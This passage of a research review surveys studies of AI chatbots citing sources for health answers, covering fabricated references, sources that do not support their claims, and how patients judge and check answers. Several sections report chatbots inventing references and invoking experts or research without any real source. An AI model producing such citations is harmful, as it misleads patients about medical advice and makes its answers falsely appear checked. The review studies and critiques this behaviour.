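Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without search in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, published in Medical Science Monitor in January. They asked three setups each of ChatGPT and Gemini for papers on guidelines for 25 ear, nose and throat topics, repeated the requests on three consecutive days, and checked all 1,947 references by hand. The two setups with search did best, with ChatGPT-4.1 getting every detail right in 51% of its references and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41%, if a missing DOI is not counted as an error.

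Many of the errors were smaller than these figures suggest. Some references had only a wrong DOI, and others had authors in the wrong order or names that seemed to come from neighbouring papers. Between 0% and 26% of references were wholly invented, depending on the setup and the day. The lists also changed from day to day, so a patient who asked again the next day could get different papers to check. No chatbot included the well-known guideline behind the question in all three of its lists for more than 20% of topics.

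Pastucha and colleagues asked the chatbots only for references and not for medical claims, so their study cannot measure whether cited sources support the claims. They also ignored any web links that the chatbots added, which a patient would probably use first. A reference with a wrong author may do no harm if the link beside it opens the right paper. Like the BMJ Open audit, the study tested models that companies have since replaced.

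### Fabricated references in newer models

Like Topaz and colleagues, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) found that newer models still invent references when working from training alone. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, they tested three models in March 2026 on topics in intensive care for brain injury and stroke. They turned web search off, asked for ten recent papers on each topic and told the models not to fabricate any. Of the 300 references, 28.3% did not exist and 55% had at least one error.

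Results from other tests vary widely. In 2023, *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* found that 31% of ChatGPT's references on kidney medicine were fabricated. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used orthopaedic guidelines and found a much lower rate. OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that retrieves documents before answering, was at the other extreme when Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested it with 150 prompts in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*.

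| Study | System | References checked | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* | ChatGPT, 2023 | 610 | 31% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | 2,736 | 7% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, search off | 100 | 27% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3, search off | 100 | 8% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Grok-4, search off | 100 | 50% |
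| Lotan and colleagues | OpenEvidence, with retrieval | 4,979 | None confirmed |
| Ekenci and Altan | ChatGPT-5.6 Luna | 228 | None |

The topics and prompts differ too much for the table to show a trend across models. It is consistent with the earlier evidence that retrieval largely prevents invented references, while newer training alone does not. Even when few references are invented, a whole list is rarely free of errors. In the ChatGPT-5 study, 49% of references were correct in every detail, but only 8% of queries produced a list with no errors. With nearly eight references per query, fewer than 1% of lists would have been free of errors if the errors were independent, so these errors also cluster.

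The type of source also matters. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested models on a dental specialty exam. About 62% of GPT-5.0's references to journal articles could be fully verified, compared with 36% of its references to books.

A model can avoid some fabrication by declining to cite, as Topaz and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.8. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5...* (Uçar, Bostan and colleagues, 2026) put 20 patient questions about rosacea, a skin condition, to those two chatbots and DeepSeek with search off, then asked each for its sources. Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the questions, and only one of its six reference lists included a fabricated source. ChatGPT and DeepSeek always gave references, but in some answers half or more of the references were fabricated. Claude's answers scored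 lower on reliability, on a scale that gives points for naming sources. Such a scale can reward a chatbot for supplying references even if they aren't real.

A missing DOI or PubMed number is a modest warning sign that a reference is fabricated. Seifi and Seyfi found that 54% of the fabricated references had neither, compared with 14% of the fully accurate ones. But three of the 85 fabricated references had a working identifier, so a reader who checked only the identifier would have accepted them.

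### Support in a 2026 model

Ekenci and Altan checked whether the sources a recent model cited supported its claims. They asked ChatGPT-4o 61 patient questions about testicular cancer in December 2024, then asked ChatGPT-5.6 Luna the same questions, word for word, in August 2026. After each answer they asked, "Can you provide references for this information?" Two reviewers then compared each source with the claims ChatGPT cited it for.

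| | December 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate answers | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| Sources of high quality | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| Sources that fully supported their claims | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| Sources that partly supported their claims | 19.9% | 11.0% |
| Sources that did not support their claims | 0% | 2.6% |

The clearest improvement was in the quality of the sources. Support for the claims rose less, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. None of the links was broken in 2026, but six sources did not support their claims at all. For example, ChatGPT cited a study comparing two doses of radiotherapy as evidence on whether to have radiotherapy or only monitoring. Each of the six was in a different answer, so about one in ten answers had such a source. In total, 31 sources did not fully support their claims. Even if each of these was in a different answer, every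 source fully supported its claims in at least 30 of the 61 answers.

These results look much better than SourceCheckup's, but the two studies measured different things. Ekenci and Altan judged sources, so a statement with no source did not count against ChatGPT. SourceCheckup, which judges statements, would count it as a failure. The testicular cancer questions were also clearly worded and based on a patient leaflet, the reviewers knew which version they were marking, and nobody could verify whether ChatGPT had searched the web.

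SourceCheckup's published results predate every model released in 2026, and none of the 2026 studies described here repeats its check of every statement. Those studies give good reason to think that chatbots with retrieval now rarely invent references, and that ChatGPT links to better sites than it used to. But they don't show whether current chatbots still make unsupported statements as often as GPT-4o did, especially in reply to the long, untidy questions that patients ask.

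A bad citation is also not a reliable sign of a wrong answer. In 2026, the urologists found four of ChatGPT's answers, on staging and treatment, misleading. Six sources did not support their claims at all, but only one of them was in a misleading answer. The other five were in answers that the urologists had judged fully accurate.

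## How do people judge an answer when they cannot see its source?

A person who reads the ibuprofen warning with no link beside it can still judge it by other cues. The warning is worded confidently, it mentions their blood pressure drug, and a pharmacist may once have told them something similar. To find out which cues people use, researchers run think-aloud studies, in which participants say what they are thinking while they do a task.

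### Fifteen people thinking aloud

Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, watched 15 adults look for health information with a chatbot. They built the chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o and made it look like a commercial product, so that everyone used the same model and screen. They and an internal medicine physician wrote six scenarios about allergies, insomnia, digestive trouble, migraines, diabetes and high blood pressure. In a video call of about an hour, each participant got two scenarios at random, imagined being the patient and asked whatever they liked. Participants were aged 21 to 78, five were 65 or over, and four had never used a chatbot. The chatbot often gave no source for its answers.

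Five participants tested the chatbot before telling it anything personal. They opened with what one of them called "trial questions", such as "what are migraines?", to see whether the reply matched what they already knew. If it didn't, they shared no further details. This test can expose a very bad system, but passing it is only weak evidence that a system is good. Thousands of web pages explain what a migraine is, so a model that gets this right may still be wrong about a rare drug interaction. The test also fails when the participant's own belief is mistaken.

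Six participants read the first few lines to see whether the chatbot had restated their question with the details they had given. If it had, they felt more confident about the rest of the reply. A restatement is good evidence that the reply addresses the right question, but the reply could still give the wrong dose.

Unexplained medical terms lowered the confidence of four participants, all older adults. When the chatbot replaced their words with terms they did not know, they assumed it had misunderstood, and they often retyped the question. Yet a reply about gastro-oesophageal reflux is probably a very good match for "burning in the chest after meals". The participants lost confidence for a reason unrelated to accuracy, and separate from any effect the terms had on comprehension. Three participants who were new to chatbots believed that medical terms would produce more accurate replies,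 so they asked the chatbot to translate their symptoms into clinical language and used that language in later questions.

Eight participants did not know how much weight to give each point in a long reply. Some coped by reading selectively. Five relied on bold headings or highlighted phrases, four skipped to the closing summary, and three scanned for words such as "doctor" or "blood test". One said she might start with the first cause listed and convince herself that she had it. People who read this way judge only part of the answer and could easily miss an exception in the middle of a paragraph.

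Five participants compared the answers with websites they knew, such as Mayo Clinic or WebMD. Three asked the chatbot for references, but some were research papers they found too technical or publications they did not recognise. One participant said that because she could not understand the references, she was not fully convinced the answer was accurate.

Ramesh and colleagues did not compare participants' trust with the accuracy of the answers, so the study shows which cues people used but not how well those cues worked. The symptoms were imaginary and a researcher was listening, which may have changed how carefully people checked. Surveys may also be an unreliable measure of how well people plan and monitor their own thinking. The participants scored an average of 16 out of 19 on a questionnaire about these skills, but in the sessions they described a good deal of difficulty using them.

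### What people say about sources

In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) ran a similar study with 27 people in the eastern United States in the summer and autumn of 2024. Each participant researched whether the herb St John's wort relieves depression, then a question of their own, using Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in turn.

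Two-thirds of the participants were concerned that ChatGPT did not cite sources, but 23 of the 27 liked something about its format or efficiency. Fifteen said they would use information from AI tools despite their doubts if it helped them look further. For example, they searched Google using terms from ChatGPT, or planned to take a summary to a doctor. Relying on a tool this way without much trust in it is fairly safe as long as people follow up. Participants were more resistant to Google's AI Overviews. Five said they skipped them, and nobody reported ending a search there. Alexa usually named its sources, but 11 participants thought those sources were poor, so seeing a source can also put people off.

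The researchers recruited participants through loose personal connections, and about three-quarters had a degree, so the group was probably more careful than the public. Wardle and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and AI Overviews now link to sources, and that people interviewed today would probably answer very differently on this point.

Patients in other studies also ask for sources. Khairat, Mehraby and colleagues interviewed 21 survivors of breast or prostate cancer in late 2024 for *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* (2025). The survivors wanted links so that they could read further and feel more confident, and they trusted sources more when these were connected to medical centres and research. One had seen AI cite invented authors and journals. Some recognised that patients differ in how well they can judge a source.

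The survivors also said they would be less likely to follow up with their clinicians if a chatbot gave evidence-based sources with its answer. Because such sources often do not support the answers, a survivor who relies on them without opening them could miss a mistake that a nurse or doctor would have caught. But the interviewees were partly describing a product they imagined, since the study was open to people who had never used a chatbot. All 21 also preferred a professional for advice about their cancer.

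Older adults in Macao made similar requests about AI-generated health videos in *Potential Application Value and Needs of Using Generative AI Videos* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). One of the 20 participants asked for citations for the medical facts, and another wanted the content validated by a pharmacist or doctor before acting on it. The study's set-up may have encouraged this caution, because the researchers told participants beforehand that AI content should only supplement professional advice, and health workers pointed out possible errors after each video.

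Some patients look more for a person who will take responsibility for an answer than for a document that supports it. For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 Belgian patients about software that would help doctors decide whether a biopsy is needed. One patient asked, "Where does the information come from?" and said he still could not quite grasp it. The patients generally trusted the physician, who would explain the result and take responsibility for it. That makes sense for a hospital tool, but someone asking a chatbot at home has no physician to vouch for the answer.

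### Substitute cues

Readers who cannot see an answer's source judge it by features of the answer itself and by what they already know. A cue is useful if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. If all 100 are fluent, a fluent answer still has an 80% chance of being right, so fluency is not a useful cue. If 60 of the 80 right answers match something the reader has heard from a doctor, but only five of the 20 wrong ones do, then 60 of the 65 matching answers are right, or 92%, so familiarity is a useful cue in this case.

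| Cue | When it can help | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and tidy layout | A human author's careless writing may be a sign of careless research | A language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one |
| Detail | Names and numbers give the reader something to look up | The model may have made up the dose or the trial |
| Confident tone | The speaker sounds sure only when they have good reason | The tone is the same whether the answer is right or wrong |
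| Mention of research or experts | The answer names a study that the reader can find | "Studies show" comes with no study |
| Familiarity | The reader heard the claim from an independent source | The claim is a popular myth, or both versions come from the same page |
| Agreement with prior belief | The reader knows the subject | The right answer is surprising |

The layout of an answer can affect readers' confidence even when they asked for that layout. In the study by Ramesh and colleagues, participants asked the chatbot for short lists or summaries, and when it complied, six felt more confident that they had found the right way to ask. But a chatbot can follow an instruction about format whether or not the items in its list are correct.

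A confident tone doesn't persuade everyone. One of the participants new to chatbots said the replies sounded very sure but could not tell whether they were right. In the study by Wardle and colleagues, 11 people found answers from Alexa or AI Overviews too short or too confident to be useful. These people noticed the problem because they were thinking about it aloud, so experiments that vary the tone better show how it affects ordinary readers.

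Chatbots often refer to evidence without showing any. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed real conversations on all kinds of topics from two large collections, mostly with ChatGPT. Among 368,644 answers that contained something a user could check, 31.9% mentioned research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% included a web address. The true gap may be smaller, since the saved conversations may have lost links that users saw on screen. But a model can easily generate a phrase such as "according to kidney specialists", and a reader who takes it as a citation cannot follow it up.

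About half of the participants in the study of Google, ChatGPT and Alexa mentioned familiarity as a reason for trusting an answer. One participant reported trusting an answer because it repeated what had come up earlier, and being less inclined to accept it otherwise. Wardle and colleagues connect this with the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it before, even if it is false. Checking ChatGPT against Google can also mislead people, because ChatGPT may have learnt from the same pages that Google lists, and both can repeat the same mistake. Agreement with a pharmacist who knows the patient's medicines is better evidence than agreement between the two.

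There is experimental evidence that prior belief matters in a similar way. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults written conversations in which a fictional patient received advice. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data in July 2025, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. Half of the participants read advice that most people would expect: eat less saturated fat to lower cholesterol, and seek emergency care for chest discomfort. The other half read surprising advice, which was to eat full-fat dairy but fewer carbohydrates, and to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

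On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the expected advice at 3.46 on average and the surprising advice at 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for the question about cholesterol and 0.48 for the one about chest discomfort. The gap did not depend on whether participants thought the advice came from a nurse or from AI.

Landrum and colleagues treat all of the advice as accurate, so they interpret the results as showing that people doubt correct answers that go against common sense, most of all when the stakes are high. Some of that doubt may have been sensible. Many guidelines recommend limiting saturated fat, so a well-informed reader could reasonably question the advice on dairy. With chest discomfort, an unnecessary trip to hospital does much less harm than a missed heart attack. The result still shows a difficulty for chatbots, because the answers people most need often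 correct a mistaken belief.

With so many unreliable cues, people are likely to struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment with medical, gardening and mathematical questions that compared people's trust in correct and incorrect chatbot answers before they learned which were correct. People trusted the correct answers more, but only by 0.084 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference was this small even though some of the answers carried labels with sources or confidence levels.

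### Do people treat the chatbot as the source?

If readers do not know which documents an answer draws on, they may judge the chatbot as they would a person giving advice. Landrum and colleagues tested this by telling each participant that the advice came from a registered nurse replying through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system.

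| Stated source | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Patient should follow it (1–4) | Competence of the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

Participants trusted the human nurse most, but they rated both AI systems above the middle of the scale for competence. They did not distinguish significantly between the AI nurse and ChatGPT, even though the AI nurse's description was in effect a claim about where its answers came from. ChatGPT's familiar name may have made up for its lack of medical training, or people may have already assumed that it was trained on the medical literature.

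The paper argues that the message matters more than the source, but the message had the larger effect only on judgments of whether the patient should follow the advice. The two mattered about equally for credibility, where ratings of expected and surprising advice differed by 0.34 points, and ratings of the nurse and the AI systems differed by 0.32 and 0.40. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of the source, because the researchers removed participants who could not correctly name it. Outside experiments, many people probably don't notice where advice comes from, so the source cannot influence them.

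However, participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine, agreeing for example that home remedies are often better than prescribed ones, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak, at 0.18, and did not appear for ChatGPT. Still, some people who would not listen to a clinic might listen to a chatbot, which is helpful if its answer is right.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested separately how an answer's wording and its stated source affect trust. They took 75 health questions with answers by professionals and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. In an online survey, 142 people each read six answers, either all by professionals or all by GPT-4. Three were labelled as written by a human professional and three as written by AI, regardless of who had written them. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

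| Actual author | Labelled "human professional" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

The same text scored 0.20 to 0.25 points lower when it was labelled as AI-written. GPT-4's answers scored slightly higher than the professionals' under either label, by 0.06 and 0.11 points. So people preferred GPT-4's writing but trusted it less when it was labelled as AI-written. Both effects are small, and about nine in ten participants were under 35. The researchers kept only the GPT-4 answers that were consistent with the professionals', so the study cannot show whether people would have noticed a wrong one.

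The participants' comments suggest that a label affects people's judgement partly by prompting them to guess where the answer came from. One participant trusted professionals more because professionals had learnt facts at school, while AI had learnt from online sources that were not all factual. Others thought AI might have more information than any single expert because it could draw on more databases. People make these guesses with little information. In the study by Wardle and colleagues, some participants thought ChatGPT simply summarised Google, and only five of the 27 mentioned that training data could affect the answers.

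People who judge a chatbot as a single source don't arrive at well-founded trust, because its reputation is the same whether a given answer is right or wrong. Reputation can help them choose between two chatbots, but to decide which answers to doubt, they need evidence about the particular answer. The most direct way to get that evidence is to check the answer.

### How often do people check?

Most people in these studies say that sources matter, but far fewer may look for them. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what a chatbot told them, while 30 had followed its advice, so at least 18 followed advice they had not cross-checked.

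These rates come from only 63 people, so the true rate of cross-checking among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%, and the rate of following advice from 36% to 60%. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The lower rate of following advice makes the low rate of checking a little less worrying, because people have less reason to check an answer they do not intend to use.

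Newer surveys are larger but measure different things. In an online Harris Poll of 2,057 US adults, reported in Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026), nine in ten of those who had used AI for medical information said they took steps to check it. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that in KFF's first 2026 poll, about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. Younger adults were more likely than older ones not to follow up.

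| Source | Whom or what it covers | What counted as checking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and Bickmore | 63 chatbot users | Cross-checking the information | 19% |
| Biswas and Lin | 368,644 exchanges on all topics | Questioning or disputing the answer in the next message | 28.7% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 15 people under observation | Comparing answers with a familiar website | 33% |
| KFF, first poll | US adults who used AI for physical health advice | Following up with a professional | about 58% |
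| Merck Manuals | US adults who used AI for medical information | Taking steps to check the information | about 90% |

Changes in behaviour over a year or so cannot explain a range as wide as 19% to 90%. "Taking steps to check" could mean anything from reading a second website to asking the chatbot whether it is sure, and most people would like to think they do something like that. Merck Manuals also publishes medical references, so it has an interest in people checking what AI tells them. KFF's question is more concrete, but seeing a doctor is different from verifying an answer, because a patient may go for treatment and never mention the chatbot.

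The conversation records do not rely on self-report, but they include only cases in which the user wrote back, and they do not show whether anyone opened a link or searched elsewhere. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort users' replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the sampled labels for checking and challenging. Most of the recorded checks are weak. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the system that made the claim also answers the question, and its reply may be no better founded than the original answer.

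KFF suggests that few people validate what they read because most are confident that they can tell true information from false. Another likely reason is that people turn to chatbots mainly for speed, and looking up every statement would use up the time they saved. Participants in the study by Wardle and colleagues said they were more likely to verify an answer when the problem was serious, which seems a sensible way to limit the effort. But this requires knowing which problems are serious, and someone who asks whether chest discomfort is just indigestion may be relying on the chatbot to tell them.

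Checking an answer against other sources does not always resolve the uncertainty. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, describes people who compared answers from chatbots, doctors and websites. One user found that Gemini suggested a disease that ChatGPT had not mentioned. Another was still confused about what might be causing the symptoms after asking AI, searching Google and seeking professional care.

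## Does showing sources improve people's judgement?

A link after the ibuprofen warning could make readers trust the warning more, prompt them to open the page and check, or help them believe the warning if it is right and doubt it if it is wrong. Only the third effect improves their judgement.

One way to measure people's judgement is to subtract the share of wrong answers they accept from the share of right answers they accept. If people accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the gap is 20 points. If adding links raised both shares by ten points, the gap would still be 20. People would follow more good advice and more bad advice, but would be no better at telling them apart.

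Few experiments on this subject use health questions. Several of the best use questions about general knowledge or public policy, where people may have less reason to be careful.

### Links and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own, on any topic. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one or five, and rated their trust from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust by about 0.16 standard deviations, and four more made almost no difference.

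For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant links with random ones from other people's questions. The abstract says that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In the statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13. The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations was limited to answers where participants had checked the citation, and it showed no significant difference.

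The lower trust in random citations is also hard to interpret. Citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over a number, which they did for about one answer in ten. For the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same, so irrelevance can hardly explain the lower ratings. The difference may be due to chance, especially as the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

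Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger test of invalid links. In a preregistered experiment, 4,927 US adults read search answers to nine questions, mostly about public policy. Links significantly increased trust in AI-written answers, and broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

Two of the nine questions were about health: how often adults need vaccines, and whether universal healthcare would be good for Americans' health. Links did not significantly increase trust for either one. However, results for a single question are less precise than the average across all nine, and only the vaccine question resembles something people ask about their own care.

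*When Should I Trust This?* included a more typical medical question, about the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The correct answer gave a usual starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Each of the 5,151 participants saw a screenshot of one answer, on labetalol, gardening or mathematics. Across the three topics, source icons below the answer did not significantly change trust compared with no icons. The topic had a larger effect, as people trusted the medical answers less than the others. Participants could not open the sources from a screenshot, so the experiment tested only how the appearance of sources affected trust.

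These results suggest that links raise trust a little on general questions, even when the links are bad. On health questions, the effect is uncertain.

### How often do people open the links?

Readers have to open a link to find out that it is bad. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) recorded clicks in a health task. In July 2025, 57 adults in the EU and UK worked through a simulated chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. The chatbot gave three answers, one of which contained a factual error. Each answer linked to two pages, one made to look like a scientific journal and the other like popular media. All the linked pages contained accurate information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct response.

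Two-thirds of participants opened no links, while four loaded source pages more than 20 times. Giving the chatbot a friendly or scientific persona did not significantly change the number of different links people opened, although the researchers had hoped it would.

Tests on general questions show similar behaviour. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment on factual questions, 189 of 308 participants never opened a source. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system.

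| Study | Topic | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degachi and colleagues | Coffee and heart health | People who opened at least one link | 33% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | General | People who opened at least one link | 39% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | General | Answers with links where the person opened one | 26% |
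| Ouyang and Narechania | General | Click rate for ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems | about 12% |
| Ding and colleagues | General | Answers with citations where the person viewed the web address | 10% |

People at home may behave differently. Someone worried about their own heart has more reason to check the sources than someone earning a few pence in a study, but won't be tested afterwards. In both the coffee study and the student study, the task gave people a reason to check, and most still did not.

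One participant in the coffee study said they had never used links in a chatbot because the point of a chatbot is to get information in one place. Others had trouble moving between browser tabs. Another was satisfied partly because the chatbot had provided links, but admitted not double-checking the answer.

Interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reasoned in much the same way. CNTI, an organisation that researches news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events. Most took linked sources as assurance that an answer was accurate and rarely opened them. They typically judged the answer by the names of the listed sites and assumed that the text reflected the pages accurately. One American saw no reason to open the links, since "you can always double check". The interviews were about news and information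 in general, and CNTI did not count how common each view was.

This reasoning would be sound if other people checked the sources and companies corrected the errors they found. A restaurant customer can rely on a hygiene certificate without inspecting the kitchen because an inspector has already done so. Usually nobody has checked a link in a chatbot's answer this way, and cited pages often do not support the claims.

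The people who most need to check a chatbot's answers may be the least likely to do so. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on general questions, found that people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to verify its answers with other sources. Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Doubtful people may check more, checking may create doubt, or both. If links raise trust, they could discourage some of the checking they make possible. So far this is only a possibility, and Li and Aral found that participants given links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw the same AI-written text without links.

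### Do links help people tell right from wrong?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* is the best test of whether links help people judge which answers to trust, because the researchers compared right and wrong answers with and without links. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta also answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were generally accurate. Participants could open them but were asked not to search elsewhere.

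| What Theta provided | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is largely because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound plausible. Links shifted the gap towards right answers by 16 points without an explanation and by about 8 points with one. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the smaller improvement is probably the better guide to everyday use.

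This is evidence that good links can make trust better founded. But even with links, people accepted between 68% and 77% of the wrong answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links also raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

People who opened a source answered more accurately than those who had links but did not open them. When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of answers from people who opened a source were correct, compared with 24.2% from those who did not. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Part of the difference may be due to the kind of person who opens links. People who opened a source also spent about two minutes on a question, twice as long as those who did not.

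Even so, 63% of people who opened a source after Theta gave a wrong answer still ended up with the wrong answer. The pages were generally accurate, so some people must have missed the relevant passage, misread it or believed Theta anyway. Outside the experiment, the page may also be wrong, and opening it would then only confirm the error.

### When checking leads to the wrong answer

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people in Germany a screen with a web search on one side and a GPT-3.5 chatbot on the other. The web results showed their sources, but the chatbot did not. Participants answered four questions about health treatments before and after using either tool or both. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials.

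| Question | Correct answer | Right before | Right after | Confidence before (1–7) | Confidence after (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.36 | 5.00 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.82 | 5.96 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.82 | 5.41 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.09 | 5.50 |

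After searching, 61.4% of answers were correct, compared with about 64% before, but people had become much more inclined to think that treatments work. The share answering "yes" rose from about 52% to 86%, which made them right about sealants and melatonin and wrong about antioxidants and traction. Before searching, they were 27.5 points more likely to say "yes" to a treatment that works than to one that doesn't, and afterwards the gap was 22.5 points. Their confidence rose on all four questions, and most people who were wrong about traction had probably been less wrong and less sure before they searched.

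Many participants paid attention to sources. Fourteen looked at where an article came from, and seven considered its age. Others compared several sources or checked what they read against what they already knew. Across the 88 searches, using at least one of these methods had almost no correlation with reaching the right answer (0.03). People may have checked more on the harder questions, which would hide some of the benefit. They used web search and the chatbot together most often on the antioxidant and traction questions, and only 47% of those combined searches ended in a correct answer, compared with 77% for web search alone and 76% for the chatbot alone.

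This study shows that looking at sources doesn't guarantee better judgement. If most pages about traction come from people who offer it, a reader who compares three of them will find that they agree. But the study had 22 participants and four questions and used an old model, so it can't show how well people do with a current chatbot that cites its sources.

### How chatbots display sources

Ouyang and Narechania recorded how nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, displayed references in July 2025. All nine put references within the text of the answer. Six also used a sidebar, and five also used a list at the bottom. Seven let users preview a source by moving the mouse over it. Claude always gave ten references, while ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek averaged 2.1.

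Whether a patient sees sources can depend on the version of the chatbot and whether they ask for them. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of surgical questions, ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and both DeepSeek models gave no references unless asked. Grok 4 and both Perplexity models gave them unprompted, and ChatGPT-5 Think, a version that reasons for longer, did so consistently. All nine models in the study gave references when the researchers requested them. Asking for sources may therefore be worthwhile, although the reader still has to check them.

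When Jacques and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for sources, it gave about six per question, which is a lot to read for someone who wants a quick answer.

### Would a different design help?

A link beside each sentence shows the reader which page is supposed to support which claim. With a list at the end, readers have to match sources to claims themselves, and six sources and eight statements make 48 possible pairs. More links may also encourage more checking. Ding and colleagues found that 58% of people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. The five citations appeared as a group, so this result shows the effect of their number, not their position.

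Links on every sentence could also make an answer look more thoroughly checked than it is. Suppose one of an answer's eight links is bad. A reader who opens one link at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it, and a reader who opens two has a one-in-four chance. Readers who open only good links may wrongly assume that the rest are good too. It makes more sense to first check the claim that would do the most harm if it were wrong, which in the ibuprofen answer is the warning about the kidneys.

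Quoted passages make a chatbot's claims easier to check. The reader can see the source sentence meant to support a claim without leaving the conversation or searching a long page. This fits how students used references in the study by Ouyang and Narechania, where they previewed them more often than they opened them. The eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* tended to prefer excerpts to links alone, and one liked seeing exactly which part came from the source. These are only preferences, and the paper's experiment did not include quoted passages.

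A quotation can mislead if it leaves out its context. A hospital page might say that ibuprofen is safe for most adults and, two lines later, that people on lisinopril should avoid it. Quoting only the first sentence would make a dangerous answer look well supported. Software should copy the passage directly from the page, because a language model that writes out the quotation could change or invent it.

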